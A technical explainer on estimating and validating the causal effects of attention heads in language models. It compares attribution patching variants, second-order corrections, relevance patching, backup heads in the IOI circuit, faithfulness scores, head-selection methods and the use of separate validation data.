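Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons in Pythia-12B with large effects that attribution patching underestimated until they applied GradDrop. To check whether cancellation was the cause, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, a ratio that would be 10 in the example above. The ratio was 5.35 for one neuron and 12.2 for another, which is consistent with cancellation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

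GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the compute. With this saving, the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B take about as much compute as 33 forward passes, enough to patch 33 heads directly. GradDrop also helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, because an effect that nearly cancels on one prompt often does not on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for single prompt pairs. For sets of prompts, they recommend the query-key correction alone for attention components, and plain attribution patching for components that do not feed directly into a nonlinearity.

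### What remains for a head's whole output

The query-key correction makes no difference when the unit is a head's whole output, because the estimate for that unit never approximates the head's own softmax. The recommended method for ranking heads over many prompts is therefore plain attribution patching.

Cancellation can still affect a head's output, and so can saturation in later heads. In the IOI circuit, if a name mover's attention is saturated, the gradient through its softmax is close to zero, so attribution patching underestimates the effect of the S-inhibition heads that steer it. Correcting the S-inhibition heads' own queries and keys doesn't help, because the saturated softmax is in the name mover. This may be uncommon on IOI, because the name movers' average attention to the right name is 0.58, where the sigmoid is almost at its steepest. Attention could still be saturated on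 individual prompts, though.

The estimate treats everything after the head as linear, and Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to these later layers. For neurons, they found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own activation function, with a correlation of 0.04 between the two. Correcting estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

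For example, attribution patching made the estimate for head 4.11 of GPT-2 small 4.4 times too small and ranked it only 27th, although the head is important for IOI. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues, who mapped the circuit, classify it as a previous-token head, which copies information from each token to the next. Either way, it acts early and influences the answer mainly through later heads, so its estimate depends on a long chain of approximations.

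### Averaging gradients between the two runs

One remedy for a flat starting point is to take gradients at several points. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, mixes the token encodings of the two prompts in varying proportions, runs the model on each mixture, and averages the gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the same idea to whole components. For a head with output $h$, the estimated effect of copying its corrupted output into the clean run is

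$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{IG}} = (h_{\text{corr}} - h_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_h\, m_{\text{metric}}\!\left(x_{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corr}})\right)$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ and $x_{\text{corr}}$ are the token encodings of the two prompts, $m$ is the number of points, and $m_{\text{metric}}$ is the metric. The last point is the clean run.

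The sigmoid example shows why averaging helps. Moving the score directly from −2 to 6 in five steps gives slopes of 0.240, 0.178, 0.054, 0.012 and 0.002. Their average is 0.097, so the predicted change is −8 × 0.097 = −0.78. This is much closer to the true change of −0.88 than the −0.02 predicted from the gradient at 6 alone. Averaging also makes the KL divergence usable as a metric, because its gradient is generally nonzero at points outside the clean run.

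Hanna and colleagues use five points, which takes six forward passes and five backward passes per prompt pair. This is equivalent to about 16 forward passes, compared with about four for plain attribution patching. The compute needed still doesn't depend on the number of heads.

However, adding more points does not make EAP-IG converge to the exact patching effect. Activation patching changes one head and, through it, only the later layers, whereas mixing the prompts changes every component at once. In the AND gate from earlier, if the outputs of heads A and B rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the prompt changes, the gradient for A also rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Patching A, however, has an effect of either 0 or 1. An OR gate also gives an average gradient of 0.5. EAP-IG can therefore find heads in both kinds of gate, but its score no longer corresponds to a particular patch.

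To approximate the patch itself, a researcher would have to vary one head's output while holding the rest of the input fixed. This method converges to the exact effect but needs separate gradients for each head. Zhang and Wang estimate that, with ten points per head, it would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for models with 8 billion or more parameters.

Averaging also doesn't correct for badly matched prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that the difference in activations then includes the effects of unrelated changes in wording, and that a better gradient only measures those effects more accurately.

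### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang instead add the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion to the estimate:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the head's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that output. The matrix can be large, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$. The researcher computes $H\delta$ by taking the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$, then differentiating the result in a second backward pass.

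A single correction can still fail in a flat region, where both the gradient and the curvature are small. In the sigmoid example, it changes the estimate from −0.02 to only −0.10, while the true value is −0.88. Zhang and Wang therefore split the patch into smaller steps and apply the correction at each one. With five steps, the estimate is −0.92.

They measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

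| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well on IOI in two of the models. In Pythia-410M, the change in activation is so large that one step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, much of the error remains even after five steps. Integrated gradients along each head's own patch had a similar error (40.6%) in Gemma-2-2B. Either ten integration points are too few there, or something other than curvature causes the disagreement with activation patching.

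Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the quadratic term divided by the size of the original estimate. A value near 1 means curvature could change the estimate completely. Head 4.11 scored 1.32. Across 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

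These tools are more useful for explaining the errors than for ranking heads. The correction needs a separate second backward pass for each head, because differentiating for all heads together would mix in interactions between them. The reliability score needs the same passes, since it contains the same quadratic term. Patching a doubtful head directly takes about half as much compute as its second backward pass and gives the exact answer.

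### Replacing the gradient with relevance

Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced, costs about the same as attribution patching. It multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. In practice, this means changing the backward pass so that certain quantities count as constants:

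- In layer normalisation, the rescaling factor counts as a constant.
- The GELU activation function, $x\,\Phi(x)$, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. RelP treats this number as a constant, so the coefficient is $\Phi(x)$.
- Where a layer multiplies two signals together, as in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, RelP halves the resulting coefficient to avoid counting the product twice.

The GELU curve is flat at its minimum near $x = -0.75$, where its gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore assigns no influence to anything that acts through a neuron at that point. RelP avoids this by using a coefficient of about 0.23 there instead of the gradient.

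Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs. The table gives the Pearson correlations for five of their eight models:

| Model | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
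| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP often gives very large gains for MLPs. For attention outputs, it helps a lot in GPT-2 large and a little in most other models, but makes the estimates slightly worse in GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 small result is consistent with an earlier finding by Kramár and colleagues that holding the rescaling factor constant can hurt when the activation change is small. Jafari and colleagues did not use the available rule for attention itself, which treats attention weights as constants. That rule would give a head no credit for changing where later heads attend, so it would be a poor choice for finding S-inhibition heads.

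A method that finds better circuits does not necessarily give better estimates for single heads. GIM changes how gradients flow through the softmax and layer normalisation to find faithful circuits, which preserve the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. In Zhang and Wang's comparison, GIM's estimates of the effects of single components were significantly worse than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

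### Patching the top-ranked heads

Whichever estimate a researcher uses, the next step is to verify it. Kramár and colleagues sort components by the absolute size of their estimated effects, then patch them one at a time, starting with the largest, and replace each estimate with the exact effect.

One measure of an estimate is how many forward passes it takes to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. By this measure, attribution patching beat every tested alternative that did not use gradients, such as patching random groups of components. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text, so its success doesn't depend entirely on carefully matched pairs.

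The shortlist should be longer than the set of heads the researcher hopes to find. A shortlist of 20 heads for IOI would have missed head 4.11, but one of 30 would have included it. Patching ten more heads adds only ten forward passes per prompt pair.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* introduces Guided-AP, which uses exact measurements of some components to improve the estimates for unpatched ones. One of its two versions works on a single prompt. It patches a small sample of components, finds the median error of their estimates, and adds that amount to every unmeasured estimate. This reduced the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17–26% compared with using the same time to verify the largest estimates. But adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate leaves their signed order unchanged, so it does little to improve a ranking.

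The version for many prompts learns a separate correction for each head from calibration prompts. It reduced the error in average head effects by 75–79% on factual recall in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The increase was probably because the calibration measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large, and errors on those prompts were not typical. The method did not reliably find more of the ten most important heads on either task.

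Guided-AP can also use the learned errors to choose which heads to patch. With a budget of 16 heads per prompt, this did 18–29% worse in three of six comparisons than simple verification, which patches the heads with the largest estimates. Simple verification is therefore hard to beat for finding the most important heads. It patches heads only one at a time, so measuring the effect of the whole shortlist still requires patching those heads together.

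### Estimating what the shortlist missed

Verification cannot reveal a false negative further down the list. Kramár and colleagues therefore developed a diagnostic that puts an upper limit on the effect of any component they have not verified:

1. Set aside the top-ranked components.
2. Choose a random subset of the rest, including each component with a small probability such as 3%.
3. Patch the whole subset at once and record the effect.
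4. Repeat many times with new subsets, drawing a new prompt pair each time.
5. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.

The difference estimates the component's own effect. Because this estimate is uncertain, a statistical test then finds the smallest upper bound on the remaining components' effects that holds at a chosen confidence level.

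Suppose a researcher has verified 50 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Each subset drawn from the other 974 contains about 29 heads, so after 2,000 runs each head has been in about 60 subsets. If the average effect is 0.50 for subsets with a certain head and 0.42 for subsets without it, the head's estimated effect is 0.08. If the subsets' effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, the researcher can be 99% confident that the head's true effect is below about 0.17. The upper limit for the whole group is the highest upper limit for any head in it.

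The method saves compute only when there are many prompts or many components. For one prompt pair, patching all 974 heads would take fewer runs than the diagnostic and give exact answers. For 100 pairs, patching every head would take 97,400 runs, while 2,000 random subsets can cover the whole set of prompts.

The limit depends on several assumptions. The difference in step 5 is unbiased if the effects of components add up. When components interact, the bias is proportional to the probability of including each one, so Kramár and colleagues keep that probability low. The test also requires the measured effects to be roughly normally distributed. Because it averages signed effects, it can miss a head whose effects cancel across prompts.

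### A check on Llama-3.1-70B

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. They gave it sequences of words in an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, for which the next word should be B. The corrupted prompts had scrambled patterns. For each of the model's 5,120 heads, they replaced the head's output at the last position of the corrupted prompt with its average output over the clean prompts, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

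| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.983 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.60 |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 95% |
| Overlap of the top 50 heads | 90% |
| Overlap of the top 150 heads | 91% |

The Pearson correlation is calculated from the effects themselves, so a few large values can dominate it. Suppose 20 heads each change the probability by 0.1 and the other 5,100 typically change it by 0.0005. The 20 heads then account for more than 99% of the sum of squared effects. If the estimates for those heads are good, the Pearson correlation will be close to 1 even if the estimates for the rest are poor.

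The Spearman correlation compares only ranks. A head's move from 3,000th to 4,000th place counts as much as any other move of 1,000 places, even if the effects at those two ranks differ by a millionth. Most heads have effects near zero, so small errors can reorder thousands of them. Still, the ranking of these heads is not random, because the Spearman correlation would be only about 0.09 if the two methods agreed perfectly on the top 150 heads and the order of the others were random.

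The overlap is the most useful of these measures for drawing up a shortlist. The two methods shared 19 of the top 20 heads and 45 of the top 50. The high Pearson correlation does not mean the estimated effects are the right size, because halving every estimate would not change it.

Pinier and colleagues made this comparison in only one model and on one task, then used attribution patching to rank heads in 16 other models. They acknowledge that the estimates may be less accurate in those models. The RelP results show that accuracy can vary even within a model family. On IOI, the correlation between attribution patching and activation patching for attention outputs was 0.979 in GPT-2 small but 0.461 in GPT-2 large. A researcher working with a new model can check the estimates by running activation patching on every head for a few prompt pairs.

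## From a ranking of heads to a set tested together

Attribution scores and single-head patches describe a change to one head at a time. A claim about a set of heads needs the effect of changing all of them at once, and the single effects do not determine it. For two heads A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the loss from patching both as

$$\Delta_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B + I_{AB}$$

The interaction $I_{AB}$ is how much the loss from removing one head changes when the other has already been removed. Larger sets have an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on. A set of ten heads has ten single effects and 1,013 interactions, and a ranking of single heads includes none of the interactions.

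### Redundant heads, backups and heads that need each other

Suppose only two heads matter for a prompt pair, and the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If the heads are redundant, as in the OR gate described earlier, removing either one from the clean run leaves the logit difference at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0.

A backup head writes only when another head is missing. Suppose head A writes the right name and adds 3 points to the score, and its backup, head B, restores 2 of those points when A is removed. Removing A alone then lowers the score by 1 point, removing B alone has no effect, and removing both lowers it by 3.

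If both heads are required, as in an AND gate, removing either one lowers the metric by 3, and so does removing both. The single effects therefore add up to 6, twice the joint effect.

The table shows the loss from removing heads in the clean run and the gain from restoring their clean outputs in the corrupted run.

| How A and B combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Restore A | Restore B | Restore both |
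|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B is a backup for A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both needed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Patching in both directions finds redundant heads and heads that depend on each other. It does not find the backup, which scores zero in both directions because its clean output contains nothing to copy. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head, so no ranking based on those measurements of the intact model can distinguish the two.

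### What happens when the name movers are missing

The IOI circuit contains real backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for the heads with the largest direct effect on the output after the removal, and called the top eight "backup name movers".

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured how much the backups took over. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs to stop them compensating, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so testing the name movers alone would have understated their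 importance.

The label "backup" covers heads that behave quite differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each head's effect changes when the name movers are removed. Head 10.2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. Head 11.2 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which closely resemble name movers, had about the same effect before and after the removal. Wang and colleagues had selected heads by the size of their effect after the removal, not by how much it grew, so heads that were already contributing could be labelled backups.

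Negative heads also help to repair the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compared each later head's contribution before and after the name movers were removed, and found that negative heads compensate differently from backup heads. Negative heads suppress names that earlier heads have copied, so they suppress the right name less when the name movers are missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair beyond IOI, on ordinary text and across model sizes and families, though removing a head usually still left a small, noticeable loss.

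Attribution patching is poor at finding the IOI backups. Gong and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. Attribution patching scored 0.65, and adding GradDrop raised this only to 0.67. Their own method, conditional co-ablation, scored 0.94. It measures each head's ablation effect once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect increases.

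The method requires the researcher to know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other trios that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The evidence is also weaker outside this circuit, where the average rank correlation between the method's scores and directly measured repair was only 0.12 across twelve tests on several kinds of head.

The circuit also has the opposite kind of interaction. S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of these earlier heads, and in every pair, removing one head reduced the effect of removing the other. Adding up the effects of removing each head alone would therefore overstate the importance of these heads as a group, although it would understate the importance of the name movers and their backups.

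### Three joint tests

A joint test changes a whole set of heads in one run. Three versions are in common use, and they support different claims.

One way to test a set of heads together is to patch their clean outputs into the corrupted run and measure how much of the behaviour recovers. High recovery shows that these outputs are enough to restore the behaviour when the other heads start from the corrupted prompt. It does not show that the set works alone, because later heads and MLPs respond to the restored signal. Miller and colleagues point out that the clean signal can also travel through connections outside the proposed circuit.

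A set can also pass this test without containing the whole mechanism, because restoring the last stage of a circuit may be enough, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example. Four heads that restore a behaviour are therefore not directly comparable with 26 heads that perform it when everything else is ablated.

Another test is to ablate the set in the clean run. A large drop in performance shows that the behaviour depends on the set as a group. The set can still matter if the drop is small, as it was for the name movers. Even a large drop doesn't show that the heads are specific to the task. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found that zeroing head 1.29 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points on mathematics, but also by 38 on general benchmarks. The test should therefore include unrelated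 tasks.

Ablating more heads can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs in GPT-2 small with those from prompts containing three unrelated names. Replacing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing only the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they help while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit's heads have been replaced, the other 118 push the model towards the wrong name, and replacing them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

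The remaining test ablates every head outside the set. If the behaviour survives, the set can perform the task without the other heads. Most studies leave the MLPs running, so the heads may still depend on them. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could not do IOI at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

The same heads can pass a test of necessity and fail a test of sufficiency. When Bair and colleagues removed five heads from each of six models, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 23 to 60 percentage points, while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about one point. But when they kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the models performed poorly.

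### Faithfulness

Researchers usually summarise the keep-only test with a faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the circuit and the full model, which Miller and colleagues express as a share of the full model's logit difference:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{LD_{\text{set only}}}{LD_{\text{full model}}}$$

For the IOI circuit, the full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so faithfulness was 3.10/3.56, or 87%. This formula subtracts no baseline, whereas recovery subtracts the corrupted run's logit difference from both the numerator and the denominator. A common variant of faithfulness subtracts the logit difference that remains when every head is ablated. If that baseline were 0.5, the circuit's faithfulness would be 2.60/3.06, or 85%.

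Scores can fall below 0% or rise above 100% because some heads work against the right answer. Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1, so the full model has a logit difference of 3. Keeping only the first head gives a score of 4/3, or 133%, while keeping only the second gives −33%, so the ablated model prefers the wrong name. A score above 100% is therefore a sign that the set leaves out something the model normally does, such as suppressing the right answer.

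A smaller circuit can also score better than a more complete one. Wang and colleagues built a simplified IOI circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its gap was only 0.1, or 97% faithfulness, compared with 87% for the full 26-head circuit. The improvement probably comes largely from leaving out heads that lower the logit difference.

To detect this kind of omission, Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same subset of heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two behaved alike. The simplified circuit failed when they removed whole classes of heads, because it lacked the full model's backups. The 26-head circuit passed this test, but a greedy search found subsets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, or 87% of the original logit difference. High faithfulness therefore does not rule out large omissions,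 even in the most thoroughly studied circuit.

### How the type of ablation changes the score

In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-evaluated the IOI circuit while varying details of the method. Several choices that might seem minor changed the score:

- Ablating connections outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole heads. When they kept each connection only at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well above 100%.
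- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for heads.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions specified by the circuit.
- Computing the mean activations from more prompts raised the score.
- Prompts that named the subject first scored differently from prompts that named the indirect object first.

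The score also varied between prompts under a single method, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points. An average of 87% can therefore include some prompts on which the circuit overshoots and others on which it fails.

Later work agrees with these findings. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with resampled ones at every position, the logit difference fell by 1.44. If the intact model started near Wang and colleagues' 3.56, the circuit's faithfulness was about 60%, whereas the same heads originally scored 87% with mean ablation at selected positions. Comparing two head sets is meaningful only when the ablation, positions, prompts and formula match.

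### The cumulative top-k curve

A simple way to turn a ranking into a set is to patch the top head, then the top two together, and so on. The cumulative top-$k$ curve plots joint recovery against $k$, the number of heads patched. Each point takes one run per prompt pair. A steep rise followed by a plateau suggests that a few heads supply most of the recoverable effect. A fall means that the latest head counteracts the others. The researcher should choose $k$ on separate validation data and compare the curve with one for random heads.

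*In-Context Fixation*, published in May 2026, gives a clear example. Pythia-1B, which has 128 heads, saw eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The model almost never answered "dog". The donor was a prompt with the same final description but correct labels, and the metric was the probability of "dog". The study ranked heads by how much each recovered alone and then patched the leading ones together:

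| Heads patched | Newly added heads | Joint recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 7.2 and 10.4 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 12.0, 14.2, 13.2 and 8.2 | 129.8% |

No head recovered more than 16.7% alone, so the individual recoveries of the top four add up to at most 66.8%. Together, the four recovered 87.6%, so their effects are not additive. With eight heads, the model gave "dog" a higher probability than on the control prompt.

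Some of this apparent cooperation may come from measuring probability instead of logits. Suppose the probability starts at 4.7% and each of four heads independently adds 0.7 to the log-odds of "dog". One head raises the probability to 9.0%, and all four raise it to 45%. If the control probability is 44%, each head alone recovers 11% of the gap, but all four together recover 102%. The curve would look strongly superadditive even though the heads do not interact before the softmax. Repeating the test with a logit difference would remove this ambiguity.

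The same study shows how a ranking can miss a good combination. It patched whole attention layers, trying all 560 combinations of three from the model's 16. The three layers with the highest individual recoveries, 7, 10 and 11, together recovered 113.5%. Layers 7, 8 and 11 together recovered 125.4%, although layer 8 alone recovered less than 11%, compared with 25.9% for layer 10. Trying every combination is feasible for layers, but there are 10.7 million ways to choose four heads from 128.

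*In-Context Fixation* describes the heads as sufficient but not necessary. The evidence for sufficiency is good, since the four heads restored most of the probability of "dog". The evidence on necessity comes from different heads, which the study chose by direct logit attribution, a measure of how strongly a head's output favours one answer. The leading heads by this measure were 10.5 and 11.2, and only 10.5 is among the top four in the patching curve. Zeroing them did not stop the model from ignoring "dog", but it also reduced accuracy on control prompts, so the model may have become worse at giving labels. The result shows that these heads are not a bottleneck, but it doesn't show whether the model would still fixate on "cat" without the four heads that restored the answer.

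### Greedy selection

Top-k selection ranks the heads only once. A greedy search measures every head, selects the best, and then measures all the others again with that head already patched or ablated. Choosing five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way takes 5,120 evaluations, compared with 1,024 for ranking them once by single ablation. In Bair and colleagues' experiments, each evaluation required running the model on a whole set of test questions.

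The repeated measurements can detect interactions between a candidate and the heads already chosen. In the backup example above, greedy removal selects A first because removing it lowers the score by 1. Removing B as well then lowers the score by another 2. But greedy removal gives no basis for choosing either head of a perfectly redundant pair, since removing either one alone has no effect. Greedy restoration has the same problem with two heads that have an effect only when both are restored.

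Bair and colleagues compared greedy and one-shot selection by ablating the five heads that each method selected. On rhyming, ablating the greedy set lowered accuracy by 59 percentage points, and ablating the one-shot set lowered it by 43. The drops were 88 and 60 points on swearing, and 55 and 48 on mathematics. The size of the greedy search's advantage therefore depends on the task.

Chen and colleagues analysed which inputs different searches recover when several inputs to a component are interchangeable. With patches into the clean run, a greedy search keeps one input, which depends on the search order, and a gradient ranking keeps none. With patches into the corrupted run, the same problem arises when the inputs are all needed.

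Their remedy is to search in both directions and combine the results. On IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing same-sized circuits found by searching in one direction. The improvement was largest for edge attribution patching. Faithfulness was about the same, as expected for a method that mainly adds redundant parts.

### Learned gates

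Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, optimise all heads at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and train only the gates, leaving the model's weights fixed:

1. Fit the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible.
2. Starting from these values, fit them again with a small pressure towards 1.
3. Return to the values from step 1 and fit them with a small pressure towards 0.

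A head helps with the task if its gate stays high even under pressure towards 0, and interferes with it if its gate stays low even under pressure towards 1. If the gate follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant, at least given the state of the other heads. Fitting the gates takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters, and works on ordinary text without matched prompt pairs. But it requires gradients, and it has the problems of zero ablation, because a closed gate sets the head's output to zero.

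Because the gates change together, the method can find combinations that single-head measurements miss. But when several combinations work, each fit finds only one. Nam and colleagues fitted gates ten times for each model and task, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Across tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one fit. At most 1.5% of a model's heads helped in every fit on grammar, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics.

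Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads with little overlap, each sufficient for the task. Some of the variation between fits could also be noise, particularly for heads with weak effects. Either way, one fit does not show that its set is the only one that works, and it takes several fits to see which heads recur.

### Random knockouts

Bair and colleagues zero many random subsets of heads rather than measuring heads individually. They record the model's accuracy each time, then fit a linear model that predicts accuracy from which heads were zeroed. The fitting method, Lasso, penalises non-zero coefficients, so most heads get a coefficient of zero. The heads with the most negative coefficients form the set.

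This method works with few measurements if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. In the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, it used 100 or 200 evaluations, while the greedy search used 5,120. On swearing, it did almost as well as the greedy search, with a drop of 85 points compared with 88. On rhyming, it did worse than even the one-shot ranking, with a drop of 35 points compared with 43. It also works with metrics that have no useful gradient, such as the accuracy of a model's written answers.

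The linear model treats interactions as noise, but some of them still affect the scores. Suppose each head in the two-head examples has a 10% chance of being absent. For redundant heads, removing A has an effect of 3 only when B is also absent, so A's average effect is 0.3. The backup's average effect is 0.2, because removing it has an effect of 2 in the 10% of cases where A is absent. Random knockouts therefore give both kinds of head a small score, whereas single ablation gives them zero. The Lasso penalty may still reduce these scores to zero, and the scores do not show which heads interact.

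The selected sets are only partly stable. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average a third of the five heads that ranked highest under single ablation for mathematics, and with 300 it found about half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, account for most of the effect on accuracy. Removing these two lowers accuracy by 35 points, so which heads fill the other three places in the set matters much less.

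Bair and colleagues compared the linear method with ProxySPEX, an existing method that also uses random knockouts but estimates interactions explicitly. In their test, ProxySPEX needed 500 evaluations on only 96 heads to match the linear method's results from 300 evaluations on all 1,024.

| Method | Cost of choosing five of 1,024 heads | Interactions it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by attribution score | About four forward passes per prompt pair, plus verification | None |
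| Top five by single ablation | 1,024 evaluations | None |
| Greedy selection | 5,120 evaluations | Those between a candidate and the heads already chosen |
| Learned gates | Minutes of gradient training per fit, and several fits | Those among all heads, though each fit gives one solution |
| Random knockouts with a linear model | 100–300 evaluations | None separately; their average influence enters the scores |

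A researcher can combine these methods with a moderate amount of computation. Running a greedy search on a shortlist of 50 heads takes about 250 evaluations, and patching every pair from a shortlist of 20 takes 190. Neither will find a backup that never reached the shortlist. To find one, the researcher can ablate the chosen heads and rank the rest again. Gong and colleagues tried this with AtP\*. After they removed the name movers, the probability of ranking a backup above another head rose from 0.67 to 0.94.

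## Choosing the number of heads on validation data

A cumulative top-$k$ curve shows how much of the behaviour each set size recovers, but the researcher still has to choose $k$. That choice can overfit to noise in a particular sample of prompts, just as the ranking can. A study therefore needs three separate sets of prompts: discovery data for ranking the heads, validation data for choosing $k$, and test data for the reported result.

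### How reusing prompts inflates recovery

A head's measured effect is its true average effect plus sampling error, so ranking heads by measured effect favours those whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads that have no average effect on a task, and each measured recovery has a standard error of 1 percentage point. By chance alone, the top eight heads would seem to recover about 2.7 points each. If their effects add up, patching all eight would recover about 22% of the gap on the same prompts, but roughly none of it on new prompts.

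Real rankings also contain heads with large true effects, which would rank near the top on any sample. The ranks of heads near the cut-off depend more on luck. The curve on discovery prompts can therefore keep rising after adding heads has stopped helping on new prompts, which leads the researcher to keep too many heads.

Choosing $k$ introduces a similar bias. Suppose a set of eight heads truly recovers 78%, the validation estimate has a standard error of 3 points, and the researcher accepts any set that scores at least 80%. This set will pass about a quarter of the time. When it does, its validation score will average about 82%, so reporting that score would overstate recovery by about 4 points on average. Scoring the chosen set on fresh test prompts removes this bias because those prompts didn't influence the choice.

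*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test suite that enforces this kind of separation. As Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, researchers find circuits on a training split and tune their methods on a validation split. They can check progress on a public test set, but the official result comes from a private one, which they can use only by uploading their circuits. The private set matters because repeated checks gradually turn a public test set into validation data.

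The private IOI prompts also use names and objects absent from the public training and test data. Without this precaution, two splits of a template-based dataset can be nearly identical, so testing a result on one of them gives little evidence about whether it carries over to new content.

IOI has 10,000 training prompts, 10,000 validation prompts and 1,000 prompts in each test set, while a multiple-choice task has only 110 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. If recovery varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points, 50 prompts give a standard error of about 4 points, which is often too imprecise to choose between neighbouring values of $k$.

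### Choosing k for held-out tasks

When a study claims that the same heads matter on other tasks, separate prompts from one task are not enough. The study needs separate tasks:

1. Rank the heads on the discovery tasks.
2. Measure the top-$k$ curve on the validation tasks and choose one $k$.
3. Freeze the list of heads, $k$, the token positions, the patch and the metric.
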